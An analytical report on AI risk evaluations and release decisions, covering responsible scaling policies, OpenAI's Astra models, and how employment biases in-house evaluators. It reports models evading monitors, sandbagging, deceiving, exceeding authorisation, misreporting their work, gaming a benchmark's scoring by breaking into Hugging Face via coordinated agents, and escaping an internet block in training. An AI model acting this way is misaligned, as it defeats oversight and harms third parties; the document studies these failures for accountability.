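| Adding safeguards | Engineers and product teams | The ability, the users and the kinds of access that the safeguards must cover |
| Guiding safety research | Researchers | A repeatable test that helps explain a failure and that nobody has used for training |
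| Warning governments and the public | Officials, legislators and customers | A result that outsiders understand and cannot easily put down to the evaluators' choices |

If executives choose the threshold after seeing the score, they can pick one that lets the launch go ahead. Researchers don't need a threshold, and they can learn from a noisy test as long as they can run it again after changing the model. Public warnings have to be simple. Most people can understand that a model invented identities to deceive programmers, but few would know what to conclude from a significant improvement on one of several corrected measures.

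METR mainly tries to help the public, governments and companies make better decisions by publishing evidence about what AI systems can do and how well safeguards work. It fears that decision-makers may not see a danger coming, or may see it but fail to coordinate, and that events could then move too fast for a response. METR also helped devise the approach behind frontier safety frameworks, but now describes this as earlier work.

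Both organisations need somebody else to act on their findings. Apollo Research acknowledged in 2023 that auditors could only make recommendations, and it wanted regulators to have the power to enforce them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Without such regulators, a developer can try to bind itself. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy implied that the company would pause if a model reached a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 dropped this implied promise in February 2026.

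In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, defends the change. He worked with METR on the original idea and writes that a long voluntary pause was never one of its main goals. He expected that a company would work hard on a safeguard it had publicly called necessary, because falling short would be embarrassing.

This seems to have worked for Anthropic's filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025, the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, so it activated the protections that its policy required. Karnofsky believes that the filters would have been easier to trick without the policy, because many departments had to cooperate on them and most had other priorities. He is less sure that the goal deserved so much effort. The public commitment also did not ensure that staff applied the safeguard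 everywhere, as the lapse with contractors' conversations shows.

The next level of the policy worked badly. Staff generally understood it to require protection against state-backed hackers stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run it. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down nearly as much.

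Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgements as a result. But his account shows a weakness in any release gate run by the developer, which is that the more a bad result would hurt the company, the more its staff want a good one. Setting the threshold in advance helps only if it leaves staff little room for interpretation.

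Karnofsky also thinks he overestimated how much tests would reveal. Developers can spend a long time in a "grey zone", where they can neither show that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its protections, it still had no compelling evidence of high risk, despite a well-resourced randomised trial.

A policy has to specify what happens in that zone. In an earlier example, a negative test left a 7.3 per cent chance that a model had a dangerous ability. On that evidence, a company that holds models back only if they probably have the ability would release it, while one that requires the chance to be below 1 per cent would not. The right default depends partly on how burdensome the precaution is. At 7.3 per cent, filtering a few subjects may be worthwhile, but few companies would stop work for years if their competitors carried on.

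Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it plans to do alone. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it considers ambitious but achievable, and risk reports that describe the current danger. Karnofsky expects staff to write more honest reports if an unwelcome conclusion does not automatically stop the company. Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk in August 2026 is consistent with his expectation, but newer models may have been more dangerous.

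The drawback is that a bad report no longer triggers a pause. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy forces the reports or roadmaps to be good. He relies on public embarrassment, performance reviews and comparison with other companies. Those pressures may well get a team to finish a filter, but they are less likely to stop a profitable launch. Karnofsky answers that no leading developer would have slowed down significantly on its own because of a policy that called for a pause. If he is right, the old promise to pause gave more reassurance than it should have.

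### How OpenAI acted on Astra's results

OpenAI's response to GPT-6 Astra shows that a developer may act without proof of danger when the required response is not too burdensome. After a few days of internal tests, the company concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking concerns.

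Further tests strengthened the conclusion. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did well on this test too, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, it broke through the defences of a browser and an operating system, both well protected.

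These results needed less interpretation than most because the tests closely matched what the threshold describes. Astra had broken into several well-defended systems, and the main remaining judgement was whether these were enough to count as the "many" in OpenAI's definition.

OpenAI then decided that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently" reduced the risk of severe harm, as its framework requires, and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for prohibited hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would need eight attempts for an even chance of getting past the refusals at least once. This estimate doesn't account for OpenAI's filters and account checks, which the attacker would still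 face. Because "sufficiently" doesn't specify a number, outsiders can't tell what refusal rate would have made the company wait.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed a weakness in another safeguard. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected and could sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI put more weight on tests in which Astra broke fewer security rules than Sol. That weighting is defensible for ordinary work, but monitoring matters most when a model is trying to evade it.

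OpenAI also restricted Astra's abilities separately. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Other customers received a version with more safety checks. These checks might wrongly interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). For a model that helps both attackers and defenders, restricting abilities separately is probably better than choosing between full release and none.

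The evaluation was only part of the reason for these measures. After the Hugging Face breach in July, the company had already paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its security. The breach was embarrassing and gave the company a practical reason to improve Astra's safeguards, so it would probably have improved them even without the formal reason that the Critical rating provided.

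### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The link between an evaluation and a release decision is tested more severely when the developer has to give up a planned launch. In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had intended to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised.

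Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It had also improved, as it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. This is useful to researchers as well as executives, since it suggests where training may have gone wrong.

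The decision is good evidence that an unwelcome result can stop a launch at OpenAI. It also shows that a release decision does not have to depend on a capability threshold. The reported faults were propensities, which an assessment of ability alone could have missed. But Jain explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" without saying how often a model may exceed its authority before OpenAI holds it back.

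The missing number became important on 17 November, when Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after withdrawing the earlier update. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. GPT-6.1's faults had also included poor reporting. The new model may have been much better than GPT-6.1 at reporting, or OpenAI may have accepted a somewhat worse result than before. Outsiders could tell which if OpenAI published its limits in advance and the scores of all three models.

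A new model can also be more dangerous than its predecessor when both score the same on alignment tests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the target software in 53.5 per cent of attempts on recently published browser flaws, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. If both models attempted unauthorised attacks equally often, the newer one would succeed about 1.7 times as often on similar targets. OpenAI responded with stricter default limits on hacking requests, which it conceded made the new models less useful for permitted security work.

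A developer that revises a model until it passes also risks selecting a model that is good at passing tests. Apollo Research warned in 2023 that repeated audits could favour the models that are best at deceiving. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. This is consistent with the warning but does not confirm it, because more capable models may be better at recognising tests however they were selected. One precaution is to withhold some tests from the people who train the model and to run those tests rarely.

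### Evaluations that come too late or cause harm

Even a perfect release gate cannot prevent harm that occurs before release. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* contrasted AI with cars and toys, which companies test before sale because the main danger is to customers. A powerful model can endanger the public while still inside the company. Thieves might steal it, employees might misuse it, or the model might pursue aims of its own during training or internal use.

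METR wanted developers to forecast abilities before training and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest. It also asked for better security, monitoring and disclosure. Timing matters because a developer can withdraw a model from customers or employees, but once the model is trained, it can be stolen even if nobody uses it. METR still considered tests before release necessary because they can prevent many kinds of misuse by customers.

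The Hugging Face incident showed that a test can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while working on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark. According to Fortune (2026), the agents involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. METR, which published its investigation in August, counted about 1,200 agents, of which some 700 joined the attack. The agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

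The number of agents mattered as well as their skill. If each of 1,200 separate runs had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a breach, the chance of at least one breach would be 70 per cent. These agents also shared information, so they were more dangerous than the same number working alone. An evaluator who uses the risk of a single run to estimate the risk of the whole test will therefore greatly underestimate it.

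OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. This points to a conflict in dangerous-capability testing, because removing a model's safeguards to bring out its full ability also creates the conditions in which containment matters most. One of Apollo Research's listed assumptions was a safe environment for developing models before an audit. The environment also has to stay safe during the audit, since a test of a model's hacking ability also tests its containment.

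Some remedies make the results less informative. AISI's simulated internet kept Astra's attacks away from real systems but also made Astra suspicious. Evaluators can also run fewer copies of the model at once, keep them from communicating and have staff ready to stop them. These measures take time and money but do less to make the task look artificial.

OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. It now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use and has promised to recommend security measures to outside testers who run risky evaluations. These changes were not enough to prevent another incident soon afterwards. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor flagged the problem after 15 minutes but that OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The company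 then paused training and other work with its most capable models and cut off their internet access before resuming. No evaluation shortly before release could have prevented this incident, because it happened during training.

### Warning governments and the public

A result published too late to stop a release can still be useful. METR published its summary of a pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model. Anthropic could have acted on private findings before then. Customers could read the summary before deciding whether to rely on the model, but legislators and journalists could not have used it to argue for a delay.

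AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra, which also came out after the launch, worked well as a public warning in one respect, because the behaviour was easy to understand. Eastern Eye reported that Astra sometimes noted that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. But the article was mainly about the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, so a hurried reader could easily have taken AISI's 29.2 per cent as a result for that model, or as the reason OpenAI withdrew it.

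In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht lists four threats to the role of evaluations in policy: misinterpretation, their close ties to the wider AI safety movement, incentives that favour less helpful tests, and the normalisation of inaction. The last is a particular danger for anyone who hopes to influence governments through repeated warnings. If alarming results appear every few months and nothing happens, officials may learn to ignore them.

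The Critical rating may already have less influence on OpenAI's decisions. In August, the company paused internal work with Astra because of a possible Critical rating. In November, it released two more models with that rating on the same day. OpenAI may have grown used to the rating, or it may have had the necessary safeguards ready by then. A published estimate of the remaining risk at each release would help outsiders judge which explanation is right.

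Real incidents may persuade governments more than test scores do. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about the Hugging Face breach and similar risks across the industry. Evaluators were useful there because they could explain what had happened and whether it was likely to happen again. Doing so depended more on METR's access to the companies and its experience with their models than on any pass mark.

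### Doubts about the whole approach

In *Reasons to Doubt the Impact of AI Risk Evaluations* (2024), Gabriel Mukobi argued that evaluations may not improve understanding of AI risks, because some risks arise outside the AI system and people may learn more by observing real use. Better understanding may also fail to reduce harm if companies do not keep their commitments and nobody can enforce them. He warned that evaluations could increase risk by encouraging someone to weaponize a newly discovered ability or by taking resources from better safety work.

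Anthropic's retreat from its implied promise supports his doubts about commitments, and the Hugging Face breach shows another way evaluations can do damage. But Anthropic built stronger filters because it could no longer show that a risk was low, and OpenAI gave up a launch because of internal tests. Both cases contradict the strongest version of the doubt, that results never change what developers do, though neither proves that the company prevented a catastrophe.

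His point about resources is harder to answer because it depends on what evaluators would otherwise have done. If they could have persuaded legislators to limit AI development directly, the years spent on thresholds may have been a mistake. Karnofsky thinks there was much less political will for such limits than he had hoped. Evaluations also have uses that do not depend on a promise to pause, such as finding faults in monitoring, and those would have been worth some effort.

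Another objection concerns the burden of proof. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that, while experts disagree about whether AI could kill everyone, companies should not continue the research unless they can prove beyond doubt that it will not. Under this rule, the model with a 7.3 per cent chance of a dangerous ability would stay in the laboratory, and the developer would have to find the missing evidence. Since tests cannot prove that an ability is absent, the rule would in practice ban frontier development, which its supporters may welcome.

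This argument is about the default, and better testing cannot settle it. People who think extinction is a serious possibility have good reason to want the developer to carry the burden of proof, while those who consider it remote will think this sacrifices far too much. Even a government that adopted the strict rule would need evaluators to judge the developer's evidence. It would also have to apply the rule before training, because a model that is never released can still be stolen or escape.

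## How employment by the developer can bias an evaluation

For most frontier models, the evidence about safety comes largely from in-house evaluators, people the developer employs to test its models. They make many decisions that no framework settles, and their employer would usually prefer to release the model.

Employment by the developer can bias an evaluation even if the evaluators falsify nothing and none of their decisions looks like misconduct. Suppose a model is dangerous and the executives will hear of it only if the evaluators get six things right. They must consider the relevant harm, set suitable criteria, elicit the dangerous capability, test for long enough, read a borderline result correctly and report it plainly. If they get each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the warning reaches the executives 74 per cent of the time. If a slight preference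 for good news lowers each rate to 85 per cent, the warning reaches them only 38 per cent of the time.

### Where a preference can enter

In-house staff usually start from the company's own list of harms, and anyone who proposes an addition creates work for colleagues. Harms that arise from the company's own conduct are even more awkward to propose. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI from twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that only quick testing would keep the launches on schedule.

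In late October, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. The two employees may therefore have been right about how much an improved monitoring system would catch, although OpenAI ran the replay already knowing what had happened.

An employee who has to turn a word such as "meaningful" into a number may choose one that suits the company. But a lenient rule does not prove that the people who wrote it wanted the model to pass. Amazon's staff helped write the lenient uplift rule in the company's weapons study, and they still reported that the model failed in the radiological domain.

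Decisions about elicitation and when to stop testing are harder for outsiders to see. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task, the evaluators face meetings, new safeguards and perhaps a delayed launch, whereas they can move on to the next task if it fails. But a failure after weak elicitation is poor evidence of safety. A reviewer with access to the company's records could compare the effort spent on different tests. If staff spent four weeks tuning the model's tools for a programming benchmark that the company advertises and four days on hacking tasks, the hacking result deserves less trust.

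Repeating a test is good practice, but even careful evaluators can bias a borderline result if they repeat only the tests with unwelcome results. Suppose they repeat every test that raises an alarm, because an alarm is serious and might be a mistake, but don't repeat tests that find nothing. They clear the model if the second run finds nothing. With the earlier figures, the model has a 20 per cent chance of having the ability, and a test detects a real ability 70 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If the runs are independent, repeating only the alarms cuts the chance of confirming a real ability from 70 to 49 per cent. A cleared model then has an 11.3 per cent chance of having the ability, instead of 7.3 per cent after a single test. The effect is smaller if both runs tend to make the same errors.

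The company also influences what its staff write and publish. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for very capable AI, resigned in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. He also thought that people often dismiss urgent warnings from industry as hype, so an employee's warning may carry less weight even when the company allows it. A company can also reassure people too readily, as Anthropic did in its first answer to METR about training pressure on a model's reasoning.

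### Pressure, deadlines, shares and the wish to please

Deliberate pressure is the easiest cause of bias to recognise, because there may be witnesses or an email when a manager tells an evaluator to soften a finding or hints at what will happen if she refuses. Deadlines can bias an evaluation without any such instruction. According to the letter, OpenAI's executives set a schedule that limited what anyone had time to find, though they did not ask anyone to change a result.

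The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges more broadly that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development above safety, and that the company broke its own policies by continuing tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. No court has yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

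Many evaluators also own shares in the company whose models they test. Suppose one of them holds shares worth $2 million, and a short delay to a release would lower the company's value by 1 per cent. The delay would cost her $20,000. If the release carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would make her shares worthless, her expected loss from releasing the model is also $20,000. If she thought only of her savings, she would be indifferent between the delay and the risk of disaster, whereas the public would prefer the delay because it would suffer most of the damage.

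Equity can also discourage people from speaking out after they leave. In 2024, OpenAI employees objected that the company had asked staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing valuable equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reported that OpenAI then said it would release former employees from these agreements. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited the company for this but thought staff might still fear being fired or sued. He had signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), about half the signatories withheld their names.

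Apollo Research suggested in 2023 that in-house auditors may show "anticipatory obedience", doing what they expect their superiors to want before anybody asks. An evaluator might drop a test that needs three more weeks because she assumes the launch team would refuse. Since nobody has refused, she has no pressure to report, and her manager may believe the evaluators had all the time they wanted. Apollo Research also thought that in-house staff might be lenient because they don't want colleagues to see them as an obstacle. Both suggestions are plausible, but Apollo Research offered no data for them and, as an outside auditor, had an interest in the conclusion.

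### Experiments on auditors

Auditors have faced a similar conflict for much longer, because the company whose accounts they check usually pays them. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued that most of the resulting bias is unconscious. In a process they called moral seduction, an auditor gives a client the benefit of the doubt on small matters and gradually comes to see the accounts as the client does, without ever deciding to be dishonest. Their argument is theoretical and draws on existing psychological research.

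Some of the same researchers had tested this in experiments. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe a study in which 139 professional auditors judged the accounting in five ambiguous cases. Half imagined they had been hired by the company under audit, and half by a company doing business with it. Those who imagined working for the audited company were about 30 per cent more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules.

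In another experiment, students estimated the value of a fictional company while playing its buyer, its seller or an auditor for either side. The researchers then asked the auditors for their private estimates of the true value and promised to reward accuracy. The sellers' auditors still gave figures about 30 per cent higher than the buyers' auditors did. Since their bias now lost them money, they had probably come to believe their own estimates. An evaluator who sincerely reports that she felt no pressure may therefore still be biased.

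These results apply best to borderline cases, because the auditors' cases were ambiguous and most capability thresholds are vaguer than accounting rules. The size of the bias may differ, and could be larger for in-house evaluators, who may have years of salary, shares and friendships at stake, whereas participants only imagined a client for a short time. Many evaluators also took the job because they think AI is dangerous. Mikita Balesni, for example, wrote publicly while working at OpenAI that he considered AI more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. Such an evaluator may look harder for danger than an accountant looks for fraud. Because the experiments tested the effect of having a client, moving evaluators to another organisation may not remove the bias if the developer remains their client.

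An experiment suggests a partial remedy. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate over a lawsuit about a traffic accident, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Before negotiating, they predicted what a judge would award. When people learned their role before reading the evidence, plaintiffs predicted about $18,600 more than defendants, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they read the evidence first, the gap was about $6,900, and 6 per cent of pairs failed to settle. People seem to form the bias largely while reading the evidence. Evaluators could therefore have someone judge the transcripts of a test before learning which model wrote them or what result would delay the launch.

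### Boeing's safety staff and the 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing employees known as authorised representatives, whose duty was to act for the FAA.

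The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the findings of its investigation in September 2020, drawing on hearings, interviews and about 600,000 pages of records. It found that Boeing staff had worried in 2013 that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as part of an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed. Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid extra training because it had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

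In 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he described the outcome as catastrophic. Official guidance was based on pilots reacting within about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the result, although authorised representatives knew of it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

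The case is good evidence that people with a formal duty to the public can fail to pass on a bad result when a manufacturer employs them. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the committee was investigating a disaster, and the FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer. The survey also measured perceptions and did not include a comparison with other firms. Government employment did not guarantee independence either, since the committee criticised FAA managers for overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions.

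An in-house AI evaluator is in some ways in a weaker position than Boeing's representatives were. The representatives had a duty to a regulator that could refuse to certify the aircraft, while the AI evaluator usually answers only to the company. Aircraft engineers also had an agreed figure for how quickly a pilot should react. Without a comparable standard, an AI evaluator's managers can more easily argue that nobody knows what a worrying result means.

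### The dismissal of three safety researchers at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had been working on some of its most sensitive safety questions. Balesni and Tomek Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which was conducting its own inquiry. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the news broke on 1 October and that the three published a four-page letter a week later.

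The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* traces the dispute to an article of 1 September in The Information, a technology news outlet. The article claimed that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Balesni, its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, whom METR had hired to help analyse the breach. The investigators asked to see the researchers' phones and found that some had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies having leaked confidential information to The Information.

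OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders wrote that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in their letter. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason. It has not said publicly which information the researchers mishandled.

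All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation. Korbak says the company told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that he believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

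Balesni had argued for an agreement among developers to keep that reasoning visible. He says he had OpenAI's permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that he believes the company dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. According to Wang, OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, which leaves the reason for Wang's dismissal unclear.

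The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Companies have ordinary reasons to keep personnel matters private, a leaked model design could be very valuable to competitors, and the researchers have reputations to protect. But OpenAI has described the alleged breach so vaguely that outsiders can't tell a justified dismissal from retaliation. Some of the suspicion comes from an earlier case, in which OpenAI dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the allegation was a pretext and that OpenAI fired him for taking security concerns to the board. His case is little evidence about what happened in 2026.

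The effect on evaluations depends more on what the remaining staff believe than on who is right. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his description, and he is a party to the quarrel. An anonymous survey like Boeing's, with published results, would be better evidence than either side's word.

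The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi treats those rules as an early test of the company's intentions, since OpenAI would have endorsed the letter's general principles whether or not it meant to follow them. Clear rules would also help OpenAI, because staff who know the limits have less excuse for crossing them.

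On 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. However, under a condition that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal.

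### What in-house evaluators can do

Moving all testing outside the company would remove some of these pressures, but it would also give up major advantages of in-house testing. In-house evaluators can start while a model is still in training, when the company can most easily change it. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, whereas an employee can run the same test on every intermediate version and notice when a bad behavior first appears.

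Employees also know how the company trained the model, so they can check whether the training data contained the test answers or whether training rewarded the behaviour that now looks suspicious. An outsider who sees only the finished model might take a memorised answer as evidence of ability, or a trained response as evidence of good character.

Their findings can lead to repairs as well as warnings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before the release decision. Amazon did this when it retrained its model after the radiological result. Informal contact also helps, and few outside evaluators have such routine access to a developer's leadership. Balesni could post a proposal in a discussion channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist,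 and he discussed a later version with a board member and a senior executive.

Better access can outweigh some bias. In an invented example, in-house evaluators have an 80 per cent chance of finding a dangerous ability and plainly report 80 per cent of what they find, so they give a warning 64 per cent of the time. Outsiders with less access have a 50 per cent chance of finding it and report 95 per cent of what they find, which gives 47.5 per cent. A developer that had to choose would do better with its own staff. If it used both and their failures were independent, at least one would give a warning 81 per cent of the time. The ranking would reverse if the in-house team reported only half of what it found, so the choice depends on how far a company can raise the share of findings that its staff report.

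### Protections inside the company

A protection against one cause of bias may do nothing about another. For example, a law against retaliation doesn't correct leniency that an evaluator is unaware of.

| Cause of bias | Possible protection | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate pressure | A right to report to the board or a public authority without punishment | Managers give a different reason for the punishment |
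| Deadlines | A minimum testing period that starts again when the model changes | The company classes a large change as minor |
| Shares | Pay in cash, or a trustee who sells evaluators' shares on a fixed schedule | Colleagues with shares still resent a delay |
| Anticipatory obedience | Executives ask which tests the team left out, and why | Staff doubt that a candid answer is safe |
| Unconscious bias | Graders who don't know which result would delay the launch | The model's style gives it away |

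Companies can also change whom evaluators report to. OpenAI has a four-member Safety and Security Committee that can stop a release. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, sits on the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation but not on the board of the business, though he may attend the business board's meetings and see its safety information. According to Zimo's *On može zaustaviti AI*, Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that the committee could demand a delay until the company met certain safety conditions, but he would not say whether it had ever done so. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the public record whether taking a concern to the committee has ever changed anything.

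The committee also depends on staff to report problems, and OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised those staff. In 2026, it merged its safety work into its research organisation. It also broke up its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other groups. The company's president, Greg Brockman, promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development," according to CTech.

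There is a reasonable argument for having evaluators sit with the engineers. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, and that analysts who sit with the engineers are closer to the models. But these evaluators may also depend on the engineers' manager for promotion. They can work beside the engineers without this dependence if the safety committee decides their pay and receives their reports directly.

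Fixing the criteria beforehand protects against conscious and unconscious bias, but only if the rules cover more than the pass mark. The evaluators should also write down how long they will test, how much effort they will put into elicitation and when they will repeat a run. Requiring them to repeat runs with clean results as often as runs with alarming ones would remove the bias in the earlier example. They should give a copy of the rules to someone outside the launch team, who can then check whether anyone changed them after seeing the results.

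Employees who find that the company has broken its rules may need legal protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, a description that fits most in-house evaluators. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

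The law also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. An evaluator who reasonably believes that her company skipped a test promised in its framework can therefore report the omission without proving that the model is dangerous. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

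The act gives less protection to an employee whose doubt falls short of these conditions, such as a suspicion that another month of elicitation would have changed the result. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to outside evaluators. An employee who takes her doubts to METR has to rely on the company's permission.

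## Outside evaluators: who chooses them, who pays and who controls publication

An outside evaluator avoids several of an employee's conflicts of interest because she draws no salary from the developer, need not own its shares and doesn't depend on its managers for promotion. But the developer usually still decides whether to invite her, what she may test, how long she has and what she may publish, so most of those conflicts can return in another form.

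| Employee's conflict | What changes for an outsider | How the conflict can return |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and fear of dismissal | Another organisation employs her | The developer pays that organisation, or can choose a different one next time |
| Shares | She need not own any | Her employer sells other services to the developer |
| Deadlines | She can refuse to endorse unfinished work | The developer gives her access only days before the launch |
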